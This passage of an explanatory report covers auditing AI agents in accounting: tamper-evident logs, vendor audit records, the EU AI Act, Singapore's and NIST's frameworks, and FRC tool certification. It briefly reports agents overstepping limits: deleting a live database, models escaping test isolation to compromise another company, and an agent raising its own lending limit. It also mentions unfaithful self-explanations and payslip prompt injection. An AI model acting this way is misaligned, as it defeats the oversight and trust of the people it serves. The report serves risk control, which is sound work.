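| 4 | £2,900 | 7 × 92 + 2,900 = 3,544 | 553 |

Suppose someone changes the second amount to £2,700. The calculation now gives 8,601 and a hash of 625, which doesn't match the 140 in the log. To hide the change, they also have to replace the last three hashes with 625, 496 and 390. The altered log is then consistent, but anyone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 553, can see that something has changed.

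Removing entries from the end is easier. If someone deletes the third and fourth payments, the first two still produce 843 and 140, so the shorter log passes every check. A signature on each entry doesn't help, because the first two signatures remain valid.

To detect the deletion, the company needs an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where nobody who can change the log can reach it. For example, the software could send the current values, such as "4 entries, 553", to the external auditor every evening at six. The auditor would then know that two entries were missing, but not what they contained, so the company also needs a backup. The anchor covers only what was in the log when the software sent it, so someone who acts before six can still remove that afternoon's entries undetected.

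The function in this example is too weak for real use. Changing £7,200 to £8,197 still gives 140, so the hash would not reveal the edit. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it infeasible to find a second input with the same hash. They also apply the function to the whole entry, including the time, the tool, the arguments and the result.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace. The next is an append-only log, which doesn't allow deletion or reordering. The third level uses hash chains and the fourth uses signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the company's system.

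### What a valid signature leaves open

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key produced a file and that nobody has changed it since. Kainan and Hershman stress that a signature doesn't show that the file is complete or that its contents are true.

A signed statement is incomplete when the signing software never receives part of the evidence. If a reconciliation took three sessions and one ran on a laptop without the logging software, the statement lists only two logs, but its signature is still valid. The best check is to compare the logs with a count from another system. If the ledger contains 212 entries under the agent's login and the logs account for only 209, three entries are missing from the logs.

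An accurate log of an agent's actions can still contain false information about the business. When the agent posted the supplier's £3,600 invoice as £3,000, a complete, signed log would have accurately recorded a £3,000 posting, and finding the error would have required checking the invoice itself.

The same caution applies to the agent's stated reasons. Some logs include the text that a model generates while working on a problem, and a user can also ask it to explain a decision afterwards. Both are model output and may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. An agent might say it treated a document as a credit note because of the heading, when it had applied its rule about references ending in C.

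A company can test such an explanation by giving the agent copies of the document with a different heading and copies with a different reference, and seeing which change alters the result. It should run each version several times, because an agent can handle the same request differently each time. If the agent gave the heading as its reason but only the reference affects the result, the explanation was wrong. Testing every entry this way would take too long, so the log is mainly useful as evidence of what the agent did. An auditor can use the reasoning text to decide where to look, but shouldn't accept it as proof.

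### Is an agent easier to audit than a person?

Software can record an agent's whole run, whereas a person's reasoning leaves no log. This suggests that execution should be easier to audit than advice.

A clerk who phones a warehouse to confirm a delivery leaves no trace unless she makes a note. If an agent looked up the delivery in the warehouse system, the log would show the search, the result and the time. Software could then check 10,000 entries for the same step. Nobody could interview a clerk about that many decisions, and she may have forgotten the details or left the company.

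When a clerk has made an odd entry, an auditor can ask her about it and press her if the answer is vague. Kainan and Hershman observe that the usual controls on software changes depend on an author who can answer questions later, and there is no such person after an agent's session. The auditor could give the model the log and ask why it made the entry, but the model would be interpreting the log, not remembering the decision. The auditor therefore depends on what the log contains. Execution needs many more kinds of record than advice does, and any of them may be missing.

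The comparison is also unfair to people, because the agent is fully logged while the clerk wrote nothing down. The clerk could add a note to the entry, such as "delivery confirmed with warehouse, 3 June", and the company could save her conversation with the chatbot.

If the log is complete and protected, auditors can more easily check what the agent did and in what order. This covers much of the matching and copying in an accounts department. The advantage mostly disappears when auditors need to know why someone made a judgement, such as that a customer will eventually pay an overdue bill. It is better for a named person to make such judgements and write down the reasons, even if an agent gathered the facts.

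### What Anthropic's products record

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Its activity used to be missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, the service through which a customer's reviewers retrieve records. *Claude Cowork*, a security assessment from Syracuse University, cites a statement by Anthropic describing this gap. Anthropic advised organisations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

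Anthropic has since closed much of the gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that added transcripts of Cowork sessions for Enterprise plan customers. By late 2026, Anthropic offered three kinds of record, which are easy to confuse.

| Record | Plan | Contents | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Enterprise | Events such as sign-ins, invitations and file uploads, without the content of conversations | An export covers the last 180 days |
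| Session transcript | Enterprise | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of their results | Six years by default for sessions on a user's computer; no default period for sessions in the cloud |
| Telemetry (a stream of events sent to the customer's own systems) | Team and Enterprise | Tool names, success or failure, and approvals; the text of prompts and replies only if the customer turns it on | As long as the customer chooses |

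The audit log is the least useful of the three for reconstructing an agent's work. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists no event for a tool call.

The transcript is much better, but according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, it omits the model's reasoning text, the system prompt (the software's standing instructions to the model), tool definitions, images and PDFs. If the agent reads an invoice as a PDF, the auditor will need the original from the mailbox. By default, the service also cuts long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes (about 10,000 characters of plain English), though a reviewer can request up to about a hundred times as much.

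For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic states that the transcript shows what the model received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the agent started a script that deleted 40 files and output only a completion message, the transcript would show the command and the message, but the evidence of the deletions would be on the computer.

The transcript also marks some of the agent's earlier messages as unverified, because the user's software supplied them and Anthropic couldn't match them to a reply it had recorded. These messages are therefore not proof of what the model wrote.

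Claude Cowork's telemetry shows whether the user approved or rejected each action or existing permissions allowed it automatically, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. In current versions, it leaves out prompts, replies and tool inputs by default. Because customers on the Team plan can't retrieve transcripts, the telemetry is their main central record. However, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that it doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

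Anthropic captures sessions on users' computers only while the customer has the Compliance API turned on. According to *Visibility*, an Anthropic lesson for administrators, any gap left while it was off can't be filled in later. Deleting a chat also deletes any cloud session started from it, so a company that might need the transcript as evidence should export it soon after the run.

The records may also include little information about who authorized the work. When Cowork runs a scheduled task in the cloud, the session belongs to an agent instead of a user. The record names the person who started it if the system has that information, but has no field for the task's name or schedule. The company therefore needs its own list of scheduled tasks and the person responsible for each.

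### What OpenAI's products record

OpenAI launched its Compliance Logs Platform in December 2025. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes the logs as immutable files, each covering a set period. The first new categories covered administrators' actions, sign-ins and use of Codex. A customer can add some protection of its own by calculating a digest of each file upon download.

The logs now also cover workspace agents, which a team sets up in ChatGPT for repeated tasks. According to Elastic, whose software collects and displays these logs, they include the agents' runs, memory access and calls to connected services. For Codex, Elastic lists tool calls, prompts and responses. The memory access records could help an auditor find out when an agent used a rule like the one about references ending in C. A company should test whether the log entry identifies the rule or only shows that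 the agent opened its memory.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that other software can start a workspace agent. If a purchasing program starts one every night, no person requests the individual runs. The authority comes from whoever set up the connection, so the company should record who that was and what they allowed. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that Codex audit logs include changes to a workspace's policies, which can help establish what the agent was allowed to do on a given date.

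Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's developer platform have a different set of audit logs. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* gives no fixed retention period for these logs and doesn't guarantee that they will remain available. A company that expects to need them in three years has to save its own copies.

Neither vendor's logs can replace the accounting system's logs. A vendor can record that an agent asked to post £3,600, but the accounting system's log is better evidence of what the system accepted and whether someone changed the entry later.

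### The privacy cost of full logs

A log detailed enough for an auditor may also contain salaries, bank details, medical notes and passwords. Anthropic states that nothing masks credentials or personal data in its session transcripts. An agent that opens a payroll file for a legitimate purpose can therefore copy part of it into a log the payroll department doesn't control.

A log can reveal a lot even if it leaves out the content of prompts and responses. Cowork's telemetry always includes users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect, and a folder might be called "Disciplinary hearing, J. Smith". Logs that include full prompts also show employers how their staff worked and what they didn't know. Staff may expect more privacy than they have. For example, a ChatGPT user can lock a chat with a PIN, but OpenAI still includes its messages in the compliance logs for business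 customers.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive logs can conflict with rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which require organisations to limit the personal data they hold. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but haven't tested which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. A company could reasonably start by showing most reviewers only the actions, amounts and times, and requiring a reason before anyone opens the full text. It should also log who opens it.

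Deleting personal data from the text of a log entry breaks the hash chain. A company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its digest in the chain. It can then delete the text when the retention period ends, subject to any legal minimum. An auditor can no longer read the deleted text but can still confirm that the other entries are unchanged.

A digest can still reveal a short piece of text. If the text is an annual salary in whole pounds below £200,000, a computer can calculate the digest of every possible amount in moments and find the match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before calculating the digest, store that number with the text, and delete both together.

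## What laws and public frameworks require

Some laws require companies to keep logs and appoint reviewers, though a company may also do so for its own protection. A rule can apply to an AI system because of the system's purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan, or because of what it can do by itself, such as make payments.

Two systems that handle personal loans at an invented bank illustrate the difference. The first reads an application and comments on it for a credit officer, who makes the decision. The second is an agent that gathers the documents, scores the applicant and records a decision.

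| Rule | What brings a system within it | Legal force | Latest version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Act | Mainly its purpose | Binding law | As amended from 27 July 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Its freedom to act | Voluntary | Version 1.5, updated on 5 June 2026 |
| NIST's work on agents | Its freedom to act | Voluntary | Several documents, the newest a draft of 9 November 2026 |

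### How the AI Act decides what is high-risk

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest conditions for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III. That annex lists specific uses, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness, in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

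The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply the list. The Commission has yet to adopt a final version, and even that won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. However, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that the authorities will use the guidelines as a benchmark.

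According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. A bank can't take a credit-scoring system off the list by having an officer approve every score. The officer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

A system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, which might book travel one day and assess loan applicants the next. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, as a bank would if it set an ordinary office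 agent to score loan applicants.

### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system whose purpose is on the list as not high-risk if at least one of four conditions applies. The examples below adapt those in the draft guidelines to lending.

| Condition | A tool that might qualify | A tool that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Puts payslips and bank statements into fixed folders and marks duplicates | Labels some documents as less useful |
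| It improves the result of work a person has finished | Points out a contradiction in the officer's completed assessment | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Shows a manager where recent decisions differ from earlier ones | Evaluates the personal characteristics of the officers who made them |
| It prepares for an assessment | Finds the lending rules that apply | Recommends refusing this applicant |

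The exception never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life such as their finances, health or reliability. It also doesn't cover a minor component of a larger system if the larger system's combined output materially influences a decision about someone. The European Commission explicitly applies this second limit to agentic systems that work through linked actions, so a provider can't avoid the Act by dividing one agent into several harmless-looking ones.

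Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They have to write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The bank's agent is high-risk because it scores individual applicants. Gathering documents might be a narrow procedural task by itself, but here it contributes to the score.

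Whether the commenting tool is high-risk depends on what it comments on. If it writes "the form gives a monthly income of €2,700, but the payslip shows €2,400", it points out a discrepancy and may qualify for the exception. If it writes "this applicant may struggle to repay", it evaluates the applicant's creditworthiness and is high-risk, even though the officer makes the decision. The exception isn't available in that case because the evaluation is also profiling.

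Both systems would be outside the list if the bank used them only for loans to companies. The draft also leaves out systems for "leisure/travel loans", provided they are intended solely for services that the draft doesn't classify as essential. A tool whose main purpose is to detect forged payslips is also outside the list, even if the bank later uses its findings in a credit assessment.

### Logs and human oversight

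If both of the bank's systems are high-risk, the same articles apply to both.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
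| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 12 lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but it specifies their contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A bank therefore has to decide which fields it needs to reconstruct a loan decision.

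Six months is also too short for many audits. An auditor who examines a bank's 2028 accounts in March 2029 may want to see how an agent handled a loan in January 2028, 14 months earlier. Banks must also keep these logs with the documents that financial services law requires, and the retention periods for those documents may be longer. Other companies should set their own retention period, long enough to cover the audit.

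Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. For the commenting tool, it might be enough for the officer to know the tool's common mistakes and be able to ignore its comments. For the agent, someone needs to be able to stop it and reverse a recorded decision. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, but the General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. That restriction could affect the agent if it refuses loans without a person taking part.

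Article 26 requires that the person assigned to oversee the system have the authority to do so, and naming someone on a form does not meet that requirement. An officer who has to justify disagreeing with the agent's score, but not agreeing with it, has little practical authority to override it.

### When the duties begin

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started. Those rules, which cover credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain all four articles in the table.

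One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the others still under development. Providers therefore have no such standard to follow for logs or human oversight.

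Systems in use before the rules start may be exempt until their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but they predate the final amendment, so a company that wants to rely on the exemption would need to check the amended Article 111. An agent might lose the exemption quickly if its provider keeps replacing the model and adding tools.

### Are audit and bookkeeping tools high-risk?

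Most audit and bookkeeping tasks appear to fall outside Annex III of the EU AI Act, because the list is exhaustive and neither field is among its eight areas. Matching invoices, reconciling a supplier's account, summarising board minutes and selecting contracts for testing don't normally involve evaluating a person for any of the listed purposes. The invoice agent described earlier could therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk category even though it could pay a fraudster.

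The draft guidelines give the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk use, and this includes software an audit firm uses for its own recruitment. Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a firm that plants errors to measure how well its reviews catch them should be careful about having AI use the results to rate individual reviewers.

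The draft excludes systems that only monitor credit risk for a bank's internal purposes after it has granted a loan. By analogy, a tool that helps a bank's auditor estimate how many existing loans will go bad should be outside the list, because it doesn't affect who can borrow. The draft doesn't discuss that case, so a firm should record its reasoning. The conclusion would change if the bank reused the tool to assess new applicants.

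### Singapore's framework

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the framework that IMDA developed for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. Companies are not required to follow it. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and expects to keep updating it.

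The framework asks companies to do four things:

- Assess the risks and limit them before launch, considering what the agent can do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the agent decides for itself.
- Make people accountable, by dividing responsibilities between the company and its suppliers and requiring approval at significant points.
- Use technical controls, test the agent before launch, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
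- Tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for, and train them to oversee it without losing their own skills.

The bank's agent clearly falls within the framework. The bank might let the agent read only the files for the loan application it is working on, and require an officer's approval before it records a refusal. The bank could start with a small share of applications and expand if the results are good. If the agent later gained the power to pay out loans, the bank would have to reassess it, even though its purpose would still be lending.

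IMDA recognizes that the officer's approval may not catch errors, so version 1.5 of its framework recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Suppose officers accept 499 of 500 proposed decisions and spend an average of eight seconds on each. Eight seconds is too short to read an application, so the approvals are little evidence of whether the agent is accurate.

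The commenting tool falls outside the framework if it only answers from the documents the officer supplies. If it plans its own searches and gathers information over several steps, it may count as an agent, though it would have little power to cause harm directly. The framework builds on a more general AI framework that Singapore introduced in 2020.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST has no single framework for agents. In February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its aims include supporting open-source protocols for agents and researching their security and identity. The concept paper on identity from NIST's cyber security centre is part of this work. According to ExecutiveGov, the paper sought views on how to identify and audit agents, and on non-repudiation, which means having evidence that stops someone from later denying an action. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the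 project may lead to a practical demonstration, and that NIST's work isn't binding but often influences what supervisors expect and what buyers ask of their suppliers.

Two NIST blog posts continued the work on identity. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. Neither post creates a requirement.

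NIST's most specific advice on agents that exceed their authority, also from October, is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, and NIST's AI centre has adopted the term in its name. Their definition of an SI agent is broad enough to include the bank's loan agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

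A bank could adopt several of the practices without much change. It would test the software that monitors the agent, keep the evidence after an incident, and confirm that the agent is contained before restarting it.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The loan agent raising its own lending limit to complete an application would probably qualify. If an applicant hid text in a payslip telling the agent to approve the loan, that would not qualify, because the applicant gave the instruction. The bank needs to prepare for both, since either could produce the same bad loan.

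A separate draft report from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on agentic systems, such as the hidden text, and the defences against them. NIST published it on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. Hidden text could also distort the commenting tool's remarks, but the officer would still have a chance to notice before the bank lent any money.

### Should rules depend on purpose or autonomy?

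The main argument for rules based on what an AI system is used for is that a wrongly refused mortgage harms the applicant equally whether an agent recorded the refusal or a bank officer followed an AI's bad advice. The officer may add little protection, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely rejected a dangerous command. If the law applied only to systems that act by themselves, a company could avoid it by adding a person who routinely approves every action.

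A system's purpose is also more stable than its autonomy. A user can give a credit-scoring agent much more freedom by switching off its approval prompts, but this doesn't change its purpose. A list of regulated purposes also spares companies heavy duties for tools that don't affect anybody's rights.

Such a list is weak because agents can do serious harm outside their purpose. PocketOS's coding agent deleted a live database while working on an unrelated problem. Kainan and Hershman describe a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Annex III lists neither writing ordinary business software nor running internal security tests. The AI Act separately regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, but those duties fall on the models' developers, not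 on a company that gives an agent too much access.

The case for basing rules on autonomy is that agents can act on their surroundings, which Bengio and colleagues identify as the important difference from earlier generative AI. They describe their report as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it doesn't settle what the law should say. But its ten principles for managing agents include least privilege, traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent, which apply whether the agent handles loans or invoices. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Voluntary frameworks give developers only weak incentives to use these methods.

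If a law were based on autonomy alone, companies would dispute which systems it covered, because there is no agreed definition of an agent. The law might also impose requirements on a harmless calendar assistant but not on a tool whose advice leads officers to refuse good applicants.

The two approaches work better together, because purpose better identifies whose rights need legal protection and the system's power to act is a better guide to permissions, approvals and the ability to undo mistakes. Article 14 already combines them, but only for high-risk systems. An agent that lends €8,000 for a holiday without anyone's approval could fall outside Annex III, while a tool that only comments on an ordinary €8,000 personal loan could fall within it. For bookkeeping agents, which Annex III mostly leaves out, Singapore's framework is the more useful starting point, even for a company in the EU.

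## Testing and approving a tool before auditors rely on it

The FRC, which regulates audit firms in the UK, issued guidance on AI in March 2026. Like Singapore's framework, it is not binding, and *The risks and rewards of AI*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, calls it "non-prescriptive". The FRC says it was setting down good practice, not responding to poor audits. The guidance is written for the central teams that build a firm's tools and set its audit methods. These teams have to decide whether a tool is good enough before other auditors use it. The firm and the people authorised to sign its audit reports remain accountable for every audit, whatever tools they use.

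### Three risks to audit quality

The FRC groups the risks by whether the mistake occurs in the tool's output, in how an auditor uses it, or in the firm's instructions.

A deficient output may contain invented information, omissions, distorted meanings, poor reasoning or contradictions. The user's instructions can also cause these deficiencies. In one of the FRC's examples, a person asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one by one and combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses the controls share. If three controls over payments all depend on the same manager, each might look sound on its own, and the overall evaluation would be too favourable.

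An auditor can also misuse a correct output. The FRC describes a tool that finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes the lease summary for a summary of everything in the contracts may not look for other obligations, such as a duty to clean up a site.

Finally, the firm's methodology (its standing instructions to auditors) may not meet auditing standards. An AI tool can examine every transaction in a year instead of a sample, but it may provide weaker evidence about each one than the invoice would. If the methodology treats both kinds of evidence as equally strong, an auditor can follow it exactly, with a tool that works as designed, and still gather too little evidence. The FRC doesn't require an AI procedure to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, provided that the methodology doesn't overstate how persuasive it is and the whole audit meets the standards.

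### Four kinds of mitigation

The FRC suggests reducing the risk of deficient output through a combination of system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Design includes splitting a large task into smaller prompts, leaving arithmetic to ordinary software and removing unnecessary steps. A second model can criticise the first one's work, or one model can attempt a task several times so that a reviewer can choose the best answer. Training teaches staff when a tool is unsuitable and which mistakes it tends to make. Governance includes deciding who may write prompts or change settings.

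More of one safeguard can justify less of another. For example, a lighter review may be enough if a tool does well in tests and staff know how to use it. A firm may also accept a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure still reduces audit risk more than the alternatives would. Suppose auditors choosing contracts by hand usually find 25 of a company's 40 riskiest contracts, while a tool finds 34. The tool is the better method even though it misses six, unless those six are the most serious.

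### How certification works

Certification is a firm's own testing and approval of a tool for a stated use. Approval to summarise board minutes therefore doesn't extend to summarising leases, even if the same model does both. The firm decides how broadly to define each use. A broad use such as "reviewing contracts" would need many tests. A narrower one such as "finding refund terms in sales contracts" would need fewer, but the firm would have to certify other uses separately.

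According to the FRC, firms often evaluate a tool's inputs, examine how it works and test its outputs. Model developers may not share their training data, and suppliers may not explain the internal logic of their components. These gaps make testing the outputs more important, but the FRC doesn't treat them as a reason to reject a tool. The tests may include four kinds of case, which the table illustrates for a tool that looks for refund terms.

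| Kind of case | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Expected use | An ordinary sales contract with a clause headed "Refunds" |
| Edge case | A contract that allows refunds only through a separate letter |
| Diverse cases | Contracts from a builder, a charity and a software company |
| Known weakness | An unclear clause, to see whether the model asks for help or guesses confidently |

The FRC sets no pass mark. How many errors a firm can accept, and how serious they can be, depends on what auditors do with the output and how closely they check it. Many outputs also need qualitative assessment, so graders should have written criteria. Without them, two graders may disagree about whether an omission matters.

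A firm may release a tool to a few teams before full certification. Because the training and prompts may be unfinished, these teams often perform a full alternative procedure alongside the tool. This takes longer, but it lets the firm compare the tool's results directly with its auditors' results.

The FRC gives five reasons why a firm might certify a tool again:

- An update to a component or an input materially changes the tool's performance.
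- The firm wants to use the tool for a materially different purpose.
- Someone notices problems with its performance.
- Auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies change.
- A certain amount of time has passed.

A firm can't always tell whether an update is material without testing it. It can keep a fixed set of test cases, run them after every update and recertify the tool if the results change noticeably. The firm also needs its suppliers to give notice before they replace a model.

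### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC's two worked examples, the board-minutes tool and the contract-selection tool described earlier, differ mainly in how much a person checks.

| | Board minutes | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A summary that directs the auditor's attention | A sample of contracts for the auditor to test |
| Prompts | Prewritten and tested | Prewritten, with a separate test of each |
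| What a person checks | The summary, against the minutes | Whether the selection fits what the auditor knows about the company, and any question the tool refers |
| Who would notice an omission | The auditor, who reads the minutes | Possibly nobody |
| Likely misuse | Treating the summary as a full account of the company's year | Ignoring contracts that the tool didn't select |
| Risk in the methodology | Relatively low, because the auditor's other work doesn't change | The firm may overestimate how well the tool finds risky contracts |

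The minutes tool has instructions to include a matter when in doubt. The firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, but doesn't require perfect accuracy. The FRC says the firm would have tolerated fewer errors if the auditor didn't also have to read the minutes. The firm considered whether a more complex system could remove the need for the auditor to read them, but doubted that the models available in March 2026 would be consistent enough.

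A tool needs less testing if an auditor's reading catches some of its omissions. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool omits 10% of important matters and the auditor catches 80% of the omissions, so 2% of important matters go unnoticed. To do as well without the auditor's reading, the tool could omit only 2% itself. By the same calculation as for the clerk's samples, ruling out an omission rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence takes 149 important matters without an omission, compared with 29 for a rate of 10% or more.

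Because nobody routinely checks the contract tool's classifications, the FRC treats the tool's test results as a good proxy for its performance on real audits. This is reasonable only if the test contracts resemble the client's. The firm in the example tests contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and many or few signs of risk. It also sets criteria that a client and its contracts must meet before a team may use the tool.

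Auditors remain responsible for noticing signs that the tool has misjudged the contracts it left out. For example, a selected contract might refer to standard returns terms that also apply to 50 contracts with low scores. This safeguard depends on the selected contracts containing such a clue.

### Finding 40 high-risk contracts

In this invented case, a company has 400 sales contracts, and 40 of them carry a high risk of misstated revenue. Each of the 40 has one clause that reveals the risk. To select a contract, the tool must extract this clause and then evaluate it correctly. In tests, it extracted 95% of such clauses and correctly evaluated 90% of those it extracted.

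40 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 34.2

The tool therefore identifies about 34 of the 40 and misses about six, two at extraction and about four at evaluation. Better evaluation would help more than better extraction. Raising the evaluation rate to 95% would bring the expected number identified to 36.1, while raising the extraction rate to 99% would bring it to only 35.6.

The result on a particular audit could differ from the average. Even if the rates were exactly right and the errors independent, the number would usually fall between 30 and 38. But one company's contracts often share the same wording. If 12 of the 40 use a phrase the model misreads, it may miss all 12.

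The test results are also uncertain. If the tool found 86 of 100 high-risk contracts during certification, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 78% and 91%. At those rates, it might find about 31 to 37 of these 40 high-risk contracts.

The tool can miss a contract without the audit missing a misstatement, because the company may have accounted for the contract correctly or another audit procedure may find the error. The firm in the FRC's example starts with the assurance it needs about revenue, considers how much its other procedures will provide, and then works out how well the tool has to select contracts. Finding 34 of 40 contracts might therefore be enough for one audit but not for another.

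#### Lowering the score threshold

The tool selects contracts whose risk score is above a threshold, so a lower threshold selects more contracts. In the table, scores run from 0 to 100, and the auditor needs an hour and a half to test each contract.

| Threshold | High-risk contracts selected | Other contracts selected | Total to test | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 34 | 26 | 60 | 90 |
| 50 | 37 | 63 | 100 | 150 |
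| 40 | 38 | 142 | 180 | 270 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 identifies three more high-risk contracts and takes 60 more hours of work, or 20 hours per contract. Lowering it further to 40 identifies only one more and takes another 120 hours. A lower threshold helps when the model has found the clause but scored its risk too low. It doesn't help with the two contracts whose clauses the model never extracted, because the model has nothing from those clauses to score.

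The auditor could test a random sample of unselected contracts to look for such cases, but a small sample would probably miss them. With the threshold at 60, the tool leaves out 340 contracts, including six high-risk ones. A random sample of 20 has only about a 31% chance of including any of the six. Improving the extraction, or simply searching for words such as "refund", would probably be a better use of time.

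### Why free prompts are harder to certify

A chatbot used for advice can be harder to certify than an automated workflow, even though it may seem safer because the auditor reads every answer. A firm can check and test prewritten prompts before anyone uses them, but the FRC points out that certification can't evaluate prompts that auditors write during an audit.

One auditor might ask a chatbot to "summarise this lease", while another asks for every break clause, rent review and guarantee, with page numbers. The FRC warns that a model given a vague request may shorten every part of a document by a similar amount, even though some parts matter much more than others. Good results with the detailed prompt are therefore weak evidence that the vague one will work, and an auditor who uses the vague one may have to review the answer more thoroughly.

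A prompt library can solve much of this problem. Specialists write the prompts and the firm tests them during certification. The FRC acknowledges that even a large library can't cover everything auditors might want to ask. In the minutes example, an auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult a central team.

A firm can also measure how much a prompt's wording affects the answers. It might ask 20 auditors to write their own prompts for the same lease. If all 20 answers include the important terms, the firm has some reason to let auditors write their own prompts for similar leases. If six leave out the break clause, it should require a prompt from its library or have auditors read the lease. The FRC's reasons for stricter rules include sensitivity to the prompt and worse results from auditors' own prompts.

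A mistake in a shared library prompt can affect every audit that uses it. If the prompt for sales contracts doesn't ask about customers' right to return goods, 300 audit teams may all overlook that right. If each team wrote its own prompt, the teams would make more mistakes overall but probably not all the same one. Firms that use a library should therefore monitor results across audits, because no single team is likely to notice the pattern.

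### Agents with more freedom

The FRC says the contract tool has only "some agentic behaviour", and its fixed workflow lets a firm test each prompt in advance.

An agent that plans its own work also writes some of its own instructions. The FRC warns that it might leave out part of the goal, make an unsuitable plan, or attribute a conclusion to a component that didn't produce it. Neither worked example shows how to test an agent for these problems.

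The firm can't test every sequence of steps an agent might take. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of eight steps has 5^8, or 390,625, possible sequences. Most would never occur, but the firm can't know beforehand which ones will. It therefore has to test complete runs, repeat them, and include cases where it already knows the right answer.

*Priced, not passed* (2026) tests accounting agents in a similar way. Its software generates a year of synthetic accounts and plants defects in them. An agent then audits the accounts with up to 60 tool calls, and a program calculates its score in money. Two agents each audited 30 of these years three times. Both did better than leaving the accounts unchanged and better than flagging everything, but they did worse than a rule-based checking program when enforcement was assumed to be conservative. The study presents these results as exploratory,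 so its method is more useful to an audit firm than its scores.

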